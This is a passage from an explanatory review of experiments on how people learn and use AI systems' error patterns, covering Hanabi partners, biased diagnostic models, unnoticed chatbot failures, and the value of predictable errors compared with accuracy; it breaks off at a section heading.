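Siu and colleagues studied preferences more directly, using the cooperative card game Hanabi. Two players build five coloured piles of cards in ascending order and score up to 25 points. Each player sees her partner's cards but not her own, and they can communicate only through a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. Experienced players look for meaning beyond the literal hint, so a hint about a newly drawn card may mean "play this now". To play well, each player must therefore guess why the other made a move.

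In the 2021 experiment, 29 adults played three games with each of two AI partners, without knowing which was which. SmartBot followed rules written by a programmer. Other-Play had learned the game by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries moves and receives rewards for good results. Its developers designed the training to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners, so Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with it than with SmartBot and to prefer it.

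The scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.709), but players clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, found it more reliable and thought it was the better player. Mental workload was the only comparison without a clear winner. Players' comments suggest this was because some had stopped trying to cooperate with Other-Play and so found it undemanding. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." A low workload rating can therefore mean that someone has given up on a system, which also matters when interpreting the workload ratings from the missile game.

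Some players preferred SmartBot even though they had scored much higher with Other-Play. The clearest case in these experiments is the three people who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. All three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, although their three-game totals were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play and only 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. However, there were only three of them, and they had nothing at stake when they stated a preference. Offering them three more games for money, with a partner of their choice, would have been a stronger test.

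The 19 players who rated themselves as experts gave Other-Play much lower marks than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge useless. If the same is true in other fields, an experienced doctor may be less tolerant of a system's strange errors than a student would be.

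People may have preferred SmartBot for reasons other than its predictability, because the two partners differed in many ways and the experiment did not vary predictability separately. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, a news article about the experiment, reports that players found Other-Play unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy. But the questions meant to measure predictability asked about reliability instead, and an agent can have one without the other. In the missile game, the 30% accurate agent with a steady bias was fairly predictable but not at all reliable. Predicting a partner in Hanabi also means anticipating all its moves, good and bad, while an error boundary concerns only the mistakes.

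### A larger Hanabi experiment

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 241 people and a wider range of partners. Each participant played four games with each of two agents and then rated them. Some of the highest ratings went to learned agents called Off-Belief, so people do not seem to dislike learned partners as such. The simplest version of Off-Belief acts only on information from the game itself rather than on conventions between partners. This may make its moves easier for a stranger to interpret.

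SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings in the larger experiment. Siu and colleagues regard this as largely consistent with the 2021 result, but it is hard to reconcile with players' clear preference for SmartBot in that study. The difference may be due to the participants' experience. Most players in 2021 considered themselves experienced, while the larger experiment included many complete beginners, and novices had also rated the two agents about equally in 2021.

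People's scores with an agent only weakly predicted how they rated it as a teammate. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the correlation was 0.20, so scores accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. Obvious blunders may have mattered more. Players could press a button whenever they thought their partner's last move was questionable, and 43% of the clicks that followed a played card concerned a card the agent should have known it could not play. Ratings were also lower for agents that more often discarded cards they should have known they could play. Each additional percentage point in the rate of this mistake corresponded to a drop of 9 points on a scale that went up to 35. The exact figure is doubtful, though, because none of the non-random agents made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves when playing with other AI agents.

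People can also mistake a good move for an error. In a 2016 match of the board game Go, observers at first thought a move by the program AlphaGo was a mistake, but later recognised it as decisive. Siu and colleagues suggest that developers of cooperative systems either train the systems to avoid such moves or explain the moves to people in advance. People's trust depends partly on the errors they think they see. Someone who mistakes good recommendations for bad ones will also form a wrong idea of the error boundary, even if the true boundary is simple.

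People gave higher ratings to agents that used a greater variety of moves (again leaving out the random agent). This doesn't necessarily count against predictability, because an agent can vary its moves and still be predictable if people can see what its choices depend on. A partner that discarded a card on every turn would be easy to predict but useless. Siu and colleagues expect that people would want much more repetitive behaviour from a teammate in a factory.

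Participants in the experiment rated the statement "The bot is predictable" and said which of their two partners was more predictable. But Siu and colleagues combined these answers with those about trust, understanding and teamwork into overall ratings, so their main analysis does not show whether people preferred the partners they found predictable. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) also uses Hanabi, with 94 people who each played two games with a human, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. Like the 2021 experiment, it is limited because the partners differ in more than their predictability.

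### Alignment and clarity

People bid real money for the diagram-drawing tool, and they bid about as much when it had failed on easy diagrams as when it had failed on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to make the tool seem less predictable and therefore riskier to buy.

They explain the result by distinguishing between the alignment of a system's error pattern and its clarity. A pattern is aligned if the system fails where the user expected it to fail. It is clear if the user is certain about what the system can and cannot do. Suppose a doctor expects a classifier to struggle with patients who have several illnesses, but it fails on all patients under 30 and nobody else. The pattern is not aligned with her expectations, so she will probably need more examples to discover it. But once she has, it can be just as clear to her as the pattern she expected.

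In the experiment, errors on easy diagrams matched people's expectations less than errors on hard diagrams did. But Anthis and colleagues think both patterns were about equally clear, so the experiment cannot show whether people prefer learnable errors. For a future test, they propose making errors hard to predict by having the tool fail at random, or only when a label contains unusual characters. They expect an unclear error pattern to reduce reliance on the tool more than one that doesn't match people's expectations.

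Among participants who had seen five errors on easy diagrams, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid about 9 cents less than those who did so at least weekly. This suggests that alignment matters more to people who know little about AI, but Anthis and colleagues had not planned the comparison, so it needs confirmation. People's opinions also changed in ways their bids did not show. In questionnaires before and after the task, errors on easy diagrams had a significantly worse effect on how useful people expected AI to be (*p* = 0.036).

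Average bids are not a very sensitive measure. At 50 cents per correct diagram, a tool that succeeded 90% of the time would have been worth 45 cents per attempt, and one that succeeded half of the time 25 cents. Actual bids fell by only 6 cents when the observed success rate dropped that much, so a preference for one error pattern over another could easily go unnoticed.

A person's average bid can also stay the same after they learn the error boundary. Participants saw a sketch of each diagram before bidding on the tool. The computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Suppose the tool can draw half of the diagrams, and the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 cents. Someone who knows which diagrams it can draw should bid about 50 cents on those and nothing on the others, while someone who knows only the success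 rate should bid 25 cents on every diagram. Both bid 25 cents on average, but the person who knows the boundary gains an average of 12.5 cents per diagram, compared with 6.25 cents for the other. Comparing bids on easy and hard diagrams would reveal this benefit, as would asking people to bid for the tool before showing them the tasks.

### Choosing between accuracy and predictability

The evidence that predictable errors help is strongest for performance, weaker for trust and weakest for preference. In the missile game, people did better with the steadily biased agent when the agents were accurate enough to be useful, and they trusted it more, perhaps because they did better. In Hanabi, some people preferred a partner with whom they had scored less, but it is unknown how much predictability contributed to this. The bidding experiment shows that people do not necessarily pay less for a system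 with an unexpected error pattern. None of these experiments offered people a choice between a more accurate system and a more predictable one, so they do not support the general claim that people prefer AI systems with predictable errors.

Marvin's assembly line could be adapted to offer this choice. Participants would work with two assistants, then choose one for the remaining rounds. One would be right 80% of the time and fail according to a simple rule, while the other would be right 85% of the time and fail in no pattern. With the payoffs from the 2019 experiments, a participant who knew the rule would average 3.2 cents per round with the less accurate assistant. With the more accurate one, the best strategy would be to accept all its advice, which would average 1 cent per round.

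When people choose would matter too. Until they have learned the rule, the less accurate assistant earns them nothing on average, so they would have good reason to choose the more accurate one. Hospitals and companies are often in this position when they buy an AI system, because they can compare accuracy figures beforehand, but their staff learn how predictable its errors are only by using it.

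## When do people fail to learn or use even a simple error boundary?

The players in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game learned Marvin's error boundary under favourable conditions. They saw the result of every decision at once, the rule used only features on their screens, they had no earlier experience of Marvin, and they lost money for every mistake. Outside the game, one or more of these conditions is often missing, and people may then fail to learn or use even a very short rule. To do both, a person has to notice that the system has made errors, see the feature those errors share, take the right rule seriously even if it conflicts with what she already believes, and act on it.

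### Noticing the errors

Users cannot learn from an error they mistake for a success. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied how often people react openly when a chatbot fails. They sampled 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access in return for letting others read their chats. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, classified 62,557 of the conversations as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, such as a complaint or a correction. The failures were visible in 12% and mixed in 9%.

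Potts and Sudhof call the 79% "invisible", but a user can notice an error and say nothing. In 63% of all conversations, the user wrote only one message and so never commented on the answer. In longer conversations, the invisible share falls to 50%. The most common pattern among the invisible failures is the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly abandons the conversation. Some of these users probably left because they saw that the answer was useless. The "confidence trap", in which the chatbot states something false with complete confidence and the user accepts it, is closer to a real failure to notice. The study therefore doesn't measure how many errors people miss. It is better evidence of what developers miss, since a developer who relied on complaints would see only a small part of the error boundary.

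The labels may also be wrong. Opus 4.6 judged the conversations indirectly, from lists of signals, such as "user expresses frustration", that three AI models had extracted from them. With these lists, it agreed with a second model about failures in 94% of cases, compared with 86% when both read only the conversations. The higher agreement may not mean the labels are more accurate, because two models that read the same list can easily make the same mistake.

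Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to less than 10%, and most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so this result doesn't show what people would have noticed. The lower failure rate also makes learning slower, because a user now needs more than four times as many answers to encounter the same number of errors.

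Missing some errors is not always a serious problem. Suppose Marvin fails on every small circle, but the player notices only 70% of these failures, at random. To her, the errors look one-sided, with a 70% failure rate on small circles. Bansal and colleagues' players eventually made the best choices when the failure rate was 70%.

But people rarely miss errors at random. A lawyer might use a chatbot that invents sources whenever a question concerns events of the past year. If she asks it about both law and medicine, she may notice the invented court rulings but not the invented clinical trials. She may then conclude that the chatbot is bad at law and trust it on medicine, where she is less able to catch its errors. Her conclusion depends as much on the limits of her own knowledge as on the chatbot's. The WildChat results fit this account, since visible failures stood out most in software development,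 where many users are experts and can test the answers.

Errors are also harder to notice when nothing in the answer suggests doubt. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of the 22 participants worried about AI systems that present wrong conclusions with confidence. One, a consultant surgeon, said that a junior doctor's error usually shows in a question he forgot to ask or in the uncertainty in his voice. The interviews did not measure how often professionals miss such errors.

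### Recognising the relevant feature

A doctor who will not learn the true diagnosis for days has to judge an AI's recommendation from the case in front of her. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians can recognise a systematic fault this way. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. They read descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

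Each clinician saw two cases without AI advice, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such biased model, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen 226 of the 457 clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray on which the model had based its prediction. The table shows the change in clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the cases without AI advice.

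| Model | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | about −9 |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good. Jabbour and colleagues found that the heatmaps reduced the harm by only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

The rule about age was simple, and doctors routinely know how old their patients are. The heatmap also highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, which reveal a patient's age but not whether he has pneumonia. To use this clue, a clinician had to ask why the heatmap highlighted bones, and then guess that the model was estimating age. Many had little reason to suspect this. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the participants did not know that AI systems could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

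Heatmaps may be a poor way to reveal such rules, since they show which parts of an image influenced a model's output but not which features in those parts mattered. They do not seem to help much with ordinary models either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the further gain was not statistically significant.

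Jabbour and colleagues' experiment shows that clinicians can overlook a simple fault when they first encounter it, but three biased cases are too few to show that they could never learn it. The player whose clicks Bansal and colleagues traced needed dozens of rounds to settle on a rule with two conditions, even with immediate feedback. A clinician who used the biased model for a year and learned how her patients fared might begin to distrust its output for the oldest ones.

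"Aged 80 or over" is also a simple decision boundary, which describes the model's answers rather than its errors. An 85-year-old who has pneumonia gets a correct prediction. A clinician who knew the rule would know to ignore the prediction for such a patient, because it reflected his age and not his lungs, and to make her own diagnosis. But she could not tell from the rule which of her elderly patients the model had got wrong, because that also depended on their diseases.

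Even a feature that people recognise is useful only if they see it before they have to decide. Suppose a hospital discovers that its readmission classifier fails on patients with an unusual result in a certain blood test. If the result takes two days and the doctor has to decide today, she can't apply the rule even if she knows it.

### Giving up an earlier belief

People usually have some idea of how a system will fail before they see it fail. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* describes what happened when this idea was wrong. Participants played a small custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which two groups of five marines defend a base against waves of three enemies. They could control both groups themselves or hand one over to an AI helper. Each surviving marine earned 20 points and an undamaged supply depot earned 100, so a perfect wave was worth 300.

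The researchers made the helper stop attacking and walk towards the enemy under certain conditions. One version did this whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. The researchers set the helper up to perform poorly in about a third of the waves, so players had good reason to work out when to use it.

The researchers recorded the players' performance and mental models at three stages: without the helper, with it, and after explanations of why it acted as it did. Both measures improved with explanations, but the researchers found no evidence that either improved significantly without them. The paper does not report the number of players or the size of the effects, so the players may have learned nothing from experience, or the study may have been too small to detect modest learning.

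The players had spent 50 to 100 hours on StarCraft II and were used to commercial game AI, which developers tune to behave as players expect. Some called the helper "terrible" after a few failures and were reluctant to use it again, although it performed well in most waves. Others explained its behaviour as they would a person's, saying, for example, that it was "scared of the big enemies". A few understood the correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way.

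People can overcome a strong prior belief against the true rule, but only if they consider that rule at all. Suppose a player thinks that the helper fails at random in a third of the waves, and considers the true rule a thousand times less likely. The true rule predicts every wave correctly, while her theory gives each failure a probability of 1/3 and each success a probability of 2/3. One failure and two successes multiply the odds in favour of the true rule by 1 / (1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3) = 6.75. At that rate, a perfect statistician would overcome odds of a thousand to one in about 11 waves. But if it never occurs to the player that the number of marines could matter, more waves will not help.

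The planted rule, "an odd number of marines", is also less simple than it sounds. It is a single condition for a player who counts her marines, but she has little reason to count them in the middle of a battle. If she only sees which marines are still alive, the rule is much harder. With three marines, the combinations that leave an odd number alive form exactly Type VI, the hardest of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins's category problems.

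Wrong beliefs can also outlast a single session. *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017) cites a six-week study in which the overall structure of people's mental models hardly changed, although they dropped some early misconceptions. It also cites an experiment in which explanations improved the quality of mental models by up to 52%. In *CausalXRL* (2026), people who could see a diagram of the causes behind an agent's actions in a strategy game answered multiple-choice questions more accurately. These results only partly support the StarCraft II findings, because people can understand how an agent plays without knowing when it fails.

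Once the players in the experiment with planted failures understood the rule, they positioned their marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter, so that the helper worked normally. Similarly, someone whose expenses app misreads crumpled receipts can flatten them first. Bansal and colleagues' scheme of accepting or overriding leaves out this use of an error boundary. A boundary is more useful to people who can change a case so that the AI handles it correctly. The doctor in the readmission example cannot do this, because the rule depends on her patient's age.

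### Acting on what one knows

People may know that a system makes errors and still fail to watch for them. The classic evidence comes from cockpit research. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults do three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. The participants kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while a program monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. When the program missed one, the participant had ten seconds to spot it and press a key.

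In one group, the program's reliability never changed. It caught 87.5% of the malfunctions for half of these people and 56.25% for the other half. In the other group, its reliability alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. The program caught about 72% of the malfunctions on average in both groups.

During the first ten minutes, the groups did not differ significantly in how many of the program's misses they caught. After that, people with the alternating program did significantly better and were soon catching more than 80%, while detection in the constant group remained low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group improved but still did not catch up. Surprisingly, whether the program was good or poor made no significant difference within this group.

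Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the result to complacency. People form a fixed opinion of unchanging automation early on and then check it less. The program's error rate was constant, but nobody could know in advance when malfunctions would occur or which ones it would miss, so the result doesn't count against systems whose errors are predictable. If the program had missed only malfunctions of one particular gauge, a participant who knew this could safely have ignored the other three. Ignoring them would have become dangerous only if the program had later begun to miss their malfunctions too, as it did when the researchers switched it off.

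The constant group, too, may have detected malfunctions poorly partly because participants did not realise how many they were missing, and not only because they failed to act on what they knew. The researchers told everyone that the program was not completely reliable, but also asked them to focus on the other two tasks. A green "OK" light stayed on when the program missed a malfunction, and a malfunction that nobody caught disappeared after ten seconds.

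Workload also mattered. In a 1993 article, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh report that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the program's reliability varied. *Humans and Automation* lists workload, the machine's consistency and how noticeable its indicators are among the factors that affect how well people monitor machines. A doctor with a full ward is more like the participants who had three tasks. She may know that her classifier fails on elderly patients with high blood pressure, but still accept its advice on one of them because she didn't stop to check whether the rule applied to him.

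A more recent experiment suggests that some kinds of understanding can even make people less careful. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) gave 48 people up to 20 minutes to write a job application letter with an AI assistant that suggested ways to continue the text. They modified the assistant to insert a grammar or spelling mistake into two of every five suggestions. Before writing, half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced its suggestions.

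Those who saw the longer video knew more about how the assistant worked, but their letters contained more language errors per word, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. They also accepted more faulty suggestions for the length of their letters. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone. People in both groups said in interviews that they had noticed the mistakes, so most knew the suggestions needed checking.

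Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people relied on it too much, but they present this only as a plausible interpretation. In their pilot study with eight people, the group with the deeper explanation had instead done better, with mistakes in 11% of the suggestions they accepted, compared with 22% in the other group. Native language may also have affected the main experiment, where only 10 of the 24 people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 16 of the 24 others. Further analysis found no significant effect of native language on accepting faulty suggestions, but the analysis could easily have missed one in groups this small.

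The experiment also does not show that knowing an error boundary makes people careless, because the assistant's mistakes were placed in randomly chosen suggestions and there was no boundary to learn. The longer video taught people how the assistant worked, but this could not help them identify the faulty suggestions. People who learn how a system works may mistakenly feel that they also know when to trust it.

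Some participants may have decided that a perfect letter was not worth the time. In Bansal and colleagues' game, accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one costs 16, so accepting advice makes money on average only if it is right more than 80% of the time. If a wrong recommendation cost only 1 cent, that threshold would drop to 20%. A person who accepted every suggestion would then earn an average of 2 cents per suggestion even if only three in five were right. People who follow a system's advice where they know it often fails may therefore have learned its error boundary and decided that its errors do little harm.

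### What the design goal presupposes

A short rule makes it easier for a user to work out what a set of errors has in common, but it doesn't help her notice them. Determinism helps a little more with this, because a system that always fails on a certain kind of case gives her more chances to notice. The design goal still depends on her finding out about most errors soon enough to connect them with the case, and on the errors she misses not all coming from one part of the boundary. It also depends on the rule using features that she sees before she decides and would consider as possible causes. Where these conditions fail, a developer who knows the rule can tell her what it is, so she doesn't have to discover it.

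A doctor who knows the rule for when a system fails may still lack the time to compare each case with it, or a reason to care about the errors it predicts. The design goal therefore also depends on her having attention to spare and on errors being worse for her than the effort of overriding the system. For a developer choosing between two systems, whether users can and will apply the rule can matter more than its length. A classifier that fails on patients over 80 with kidney disease has a longer rule than one that fails on patients with low blood sodium. If the doctor's screen shows age and diagnoses but not sodium, she can use only the longer rule.

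## How much accuracy is a predictable error boundary worth?

Bansal and colleagues advise developers to give up a little accuracy if doing so makes a system's errors easier to predict, but they do not work out how much. The payoffs in their game are enough to calculate an amount. The calculation below is not theirs, and it uses a deliberately simple model.

### The break-even accuracy

Suppose that accepting a correct recommendation earns *r* cents, accepting a wrong one costs *c* cents, and doing the task oneself earns nothing. One system is right in a share *p* of cases, and its user knows exactly where it fails. She accepts all the correct recommendations and no others, so she earns *pr* per case. Another system is right in a share *q* of cases, but its errors follow no pattern she can see. She can only accept everything or nothing, so she earns either *qr* − (1 − *q*)*c* or 0, whichever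 is larger. The two systems are worth the same to her when

*q* = (*pr* + *c*) / (*r* + *c*).

With the game's payoffs (*r* = 4 and *c* = 16), an unpredictable system needs 96% accuracy to match a predictable one with 80%. If a mistake costs only 4 cents, the unpredictable system needs 90%.

In terms of errors, the formula is 1 − *q* = (1 − *p*) × *r*/(*r* + *c*), so with the game's payoffs an unpredictable system matches a predictable one when it makes a fifth as many errors. This ratio is the same at every level of accuracy, but the gap in percentage points shrinks as accuracy rises. An unpredictable system needs 96% accuracy to match a predictable one with 80%, a gap of 16 points, but it needs 99% to match one with 95%, a gap of only 4. Developers should therefore give up less accuracy for predictable errors when the available systems are more accurate.

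In the model, the user knows the rule from the first case and always applies it, all cases matter equally, and she has no other way to spot a mistake. The first of these assumptions favours the predictable system most. Suppose she earns nothing on average during the first 45 cases, while she learns the rule, and 3.2 cents per case after that. An unpredictable system with 90% accuracy earns her 2 cents per case from the start, so the predictable one catches up only after 120 cases. If half of users never learn the rule and earn nothing, average earnings fall to 1.6 cents per case, and an unpredictable system needs only 88% accuracy to match that.

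### Errors with exceptions

The earlier clinic example fixed the number of patients the rule covered, so the classifiers differed in accuracy. To isolate the effect of stochasticity, the table below keeps accuracy at 80% and varies the share of cases the rule covers. It shows the most that a user who knows the rule can earn per case, and how accurate a system with no pattern in its errors would have to be to earn her the same.

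| Errors | Cases covered by the rule | Earnings, mistake costs 16 | Matching accuracy | Earnings, mistake costs 4 | Matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 20% | 3.20 | 96% | 3.20 | 90% |
| One-sided, 0.85 | 23.5% | 3.06 | 95.3% | 3.06 | 88.2% |
| One-sided, 0.7 | 28.6% | 2.86 | 94.3% | 2.86 | 85.7% |
| Two-sided, 0.85 and 0.15 | 7.1% | 0.93 | 84.6% | 2.60 | 82.5% |
| No pattern | – | 0 | 80% | 2.40 | 80% |

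One-sided errors cost the user fairly little. If the system fails on 70% of the cases that satisfy the rule, the rule must cover 28.6% of all cases to include every error (0.2 / 0.7). She overrides the system on all of these, including the 8.6% on which it was right, and earns 4 cents on each of the remaining 71.4%.

Two-sided errors cost the user money even if she learns the rule, and they do much more damage when mistakes are expensive. In the table, only about 30% of the errors fall under the rule, and the rest occur where she accepts the system's advice. Each recommendation she accepts is right 85% of the time and earns her an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). If the error rate outside the rule rose to 20%, accepting would earn her nothing on average, and she would have no use for the system.

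### When the person also makes mistakes

The "compute" button in the game always gave the right answer, but doctors who override a classifier can be wrong. Suppose the user is right with probability *h* when she does a case herself, and the effort costs her *r* cents, so a correct answer still earns her nothing. The break-even accuracy then falls by (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*), where *p* is the predictable system's accuracy. With the game's payoffs and a predictable system that is right 80% of the time, the break-even accuracy is 94% if she is right on 90% of the cases she takes over, and 86% if she is right on half of them. If she is right on only 20%, it drops to 80%, and the predictable system no longer has an advantage.

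Here *h* is her accuracy on the cases where the system fails, which may be much lower than her overall accuracy. A doctor who is right about nine patients in ten may do no better than chance on the ones the classifier gets wrong, if those cases are hard for everyone. Before giving up accuracy for a simple boundary, a developer should find out how accurate people are on the cases inside it.

In a yes-or-no task, a user who knows the error boundary can reverse the wrong recommendations and earn *r* on every case. A system with an unpredictable error boundary would have to be perfect to match that.

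### Choosing between two models

Developers often end up with several models of similar accuracy, for example after trying different training settings. Bansal and colleagues recommend choosing the one with the less stochastic error boundary. If that model is slightly less accurate, they advise developers to estimate how many wrong recommendations people would accept because the other model's error boundary is more stochastic, and to compare this loss with the difference in accuracy.

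Suppose one model is right in 92% of cases and its errors have no pattern. A second is right in 90% and has a deterministic error boundary that users know. In 1,000 cases, users who accept everything from the first model make 80 wrong decisions. With the second model they make none, but they have to do 100 cases themselves. By the 2019 rule, the second model is clearly better, since it gives up 2 percentage points of accuracy to avoid a loss of 8.

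But the rule compares only the accuracy of decisions, and the work matters too. The first model earns $24 and the second earns $36. If a mistake cost only 1 cent, both would earn $36, and the developer would have no reason to prefer the predictable one.

The same arithmetic helps when parsimony and determinism conflict. Suppose a classifier fails on exactly two groups, old patients with high blood pressure and young patients with low blood pressure, each 10% of patients. A doctor who knows the full rule earns 3.2 cents per patient. One who remembers only the first group accepts wrong advice on everyone in the second and earns 1.6 cents. If doctors who fail to learn the full rule earn nothing, the shorter rule is better only when fewer than half of doctors would learn the full one.

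A doctor can also shorten a rule by making it too broad. Suppose a classifier fails only on old patients with high blood pressure, who make up 20% of all patients and half of the old ones. If she drops the blood pressure condition and overrides the classifier for every old patient, she earns 2.4 cents. With the game's payoffs, dropping a condition therefore costs her less than forgetting a group. If a mistake cost 4 cents, forgetting a group would cost her less, because forgetting the second group in the first example would still leave her 2.8 cents.

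### Training a model for the team

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) builds the trade-off between accuracy and usefulness into training. In its model, the user sees a recommendation and the system's confidence, and either accepts the recommendation or solves the case herself. A correct decision scores 1, a wrong one scores −*β*, and solving the case subtracts a further *λ* for effort. If she is right with probability *a* when she solves a case, she should accept whenever the confidence is at least *a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*). In the main experiments, she was always right when she solved a case, *β* was 1 and *λ* was 0.5, so she accepted at a confidence of 75% or more.

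Standard training tries to make a model's predictions accurate on all cases. The new method gives each training case the following value instead, where *P* is the probability the model assigns to the true answer:

- (1 + *β*)*P* − *β* if the confidence is high enough for her to accept;
- (1 + *β*)*a* − *β* − *λ* if it is not.

When the user solves a case herself, the value of the result does not depend on what the model predicts, so the model's errors there do no harm. A model too simple to get every case right, such as one that separates two groups with a straight line, can therefore give up accuracy on those cases to do better on the ones where she will rely on it. However, this training cannot start from an untrained model, because such a model has low confidence in every prediction and small changes to it leave the value the same. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with the most accurate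 model and retrained it.

Tests of the method used two artificial datasets and four real ones, covering credit risk (two datasets), reoffending and deaths in hospital. The table shows how retraining changed the linear models. "Expected payoff" is calculated from the model's own probabilities, and "actual payoff" from whether the final decisions were right.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in expected payoff | Change in actual payoff |
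|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 (artificial) | 85.8% | −16.5 | +0.102 | +0.061 |
| Moons (artificial) | 88.5% | −2.0 | +0.079 | −0.006 |
| Hospital deaths | 88.1% | −0.4 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% | −17.0 | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| FICO credit | 72.9% | −24.7 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| German credit | 75.4% | −1.5 | 0 | −0.019 |

The expected payoff rose on five of the six datasets, but the actual payoff fell on all four real ones. It also fell on all four with small neural networks. On the FICO and reoffending data, the retrained linear model had low confidence in every case, so the user had to do all the work and the payoff was 0.5. The original models' actual payoffs were 0.575 and 0.520, so retraining removed their small benefit.

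To check whether training had failed to find the best model, Bansal and colleagues made two-feature versions of the datasets and searched exhaustively for the best linear model. The mismatch remained. The formula seems to be part of the reason. If a model is 80% confident and right 80% of the time, accepting its advice earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, which beats the 0.5 for solving. But the formula gives 0.6 when the model is right and −0.6 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. Because it counts the model's uncertainty twice, it scores good advice below doing the work oneself unless the confidence is above about 85%.

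A direct search for the highest actual payoff found better models for both artificial datasets. On the real datasets, the payoff on new cases rose by at most 0.007, and it fell on two of them. The paper therefore shows that the most accurate model is not always the best one for a team, but it gives little evidence that developers can gain much on real data by optimizing for payoff instead.

The gains in expected payoff were generally larger when the user was less accurate. On the FICO data, for example, the gain was 0.133 with a user who was right 80% of the time and 0.013 with one who was always right. On most datasets the gains shrank as the penalty for a mistake rose. In the break-even formula, a larger penalty makes predictability more valuable, but that formula assumes that the user knows for certain where the system is right. In the training experiments she knows only the system's confidence,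 and the larger the penalty, the less often that confidence is high enough for her to accept the system's recommendation.

These experiments used a simulated user who was always rational, with no human participants. Bansal and colleagues warn that real users who accept confident advice without thinking could miss unexpected failures. They also suggest replacing the confidence threshold with the user's own idea of when the system fails. A Tesla driver, for example, may have learned to take over from Autopilot in certain weather or when the sun is low. A developer could then train the system to do well in the conditions where drivers leave it on.

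### A less accurate assistant that helped more

Li and Steyvers (2025), in a different paper also called *Beyond Accuracy*, tested such a trade with people. Each of their 110 participants watched 100 three-second animations of moving dots and said which of four colours was the most common in each. After each answer, they saw an AI assistant's answer and its confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the right one.

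Each participant worked with one of five assistants, which differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers measure how well confidence does this by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

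| Assistant's accuracy | How well confidence marks errors | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People did significantly better with the 55% accurate assistant than with any of the first three, although it was 11 points less accurate. They did as well with it as with the fourth, which was better in theory. If confidence marked every error and people's mistakes were unrelated to the assistant's, they could have reached about 81% with the 55% assistant and 84% with the fourth. They came close to this limit with the 55% assistant but not with the fourth. With only 21 to 23 people in each group, though, the difference may be due to chance.

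This is better evidence for trading away accuracy than the training experiments, since real people made the decisions. But a number on the screen indicated each likely error, so they did not have to discover or remember a rule. A simple error boundary would probably help less, at least until people had learned it. Li and Steyvers also show that the trade makes no sense when people are only guessing, because they should then always follow the AI, and the most accurate system is best.

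### When can a team beat its better member?

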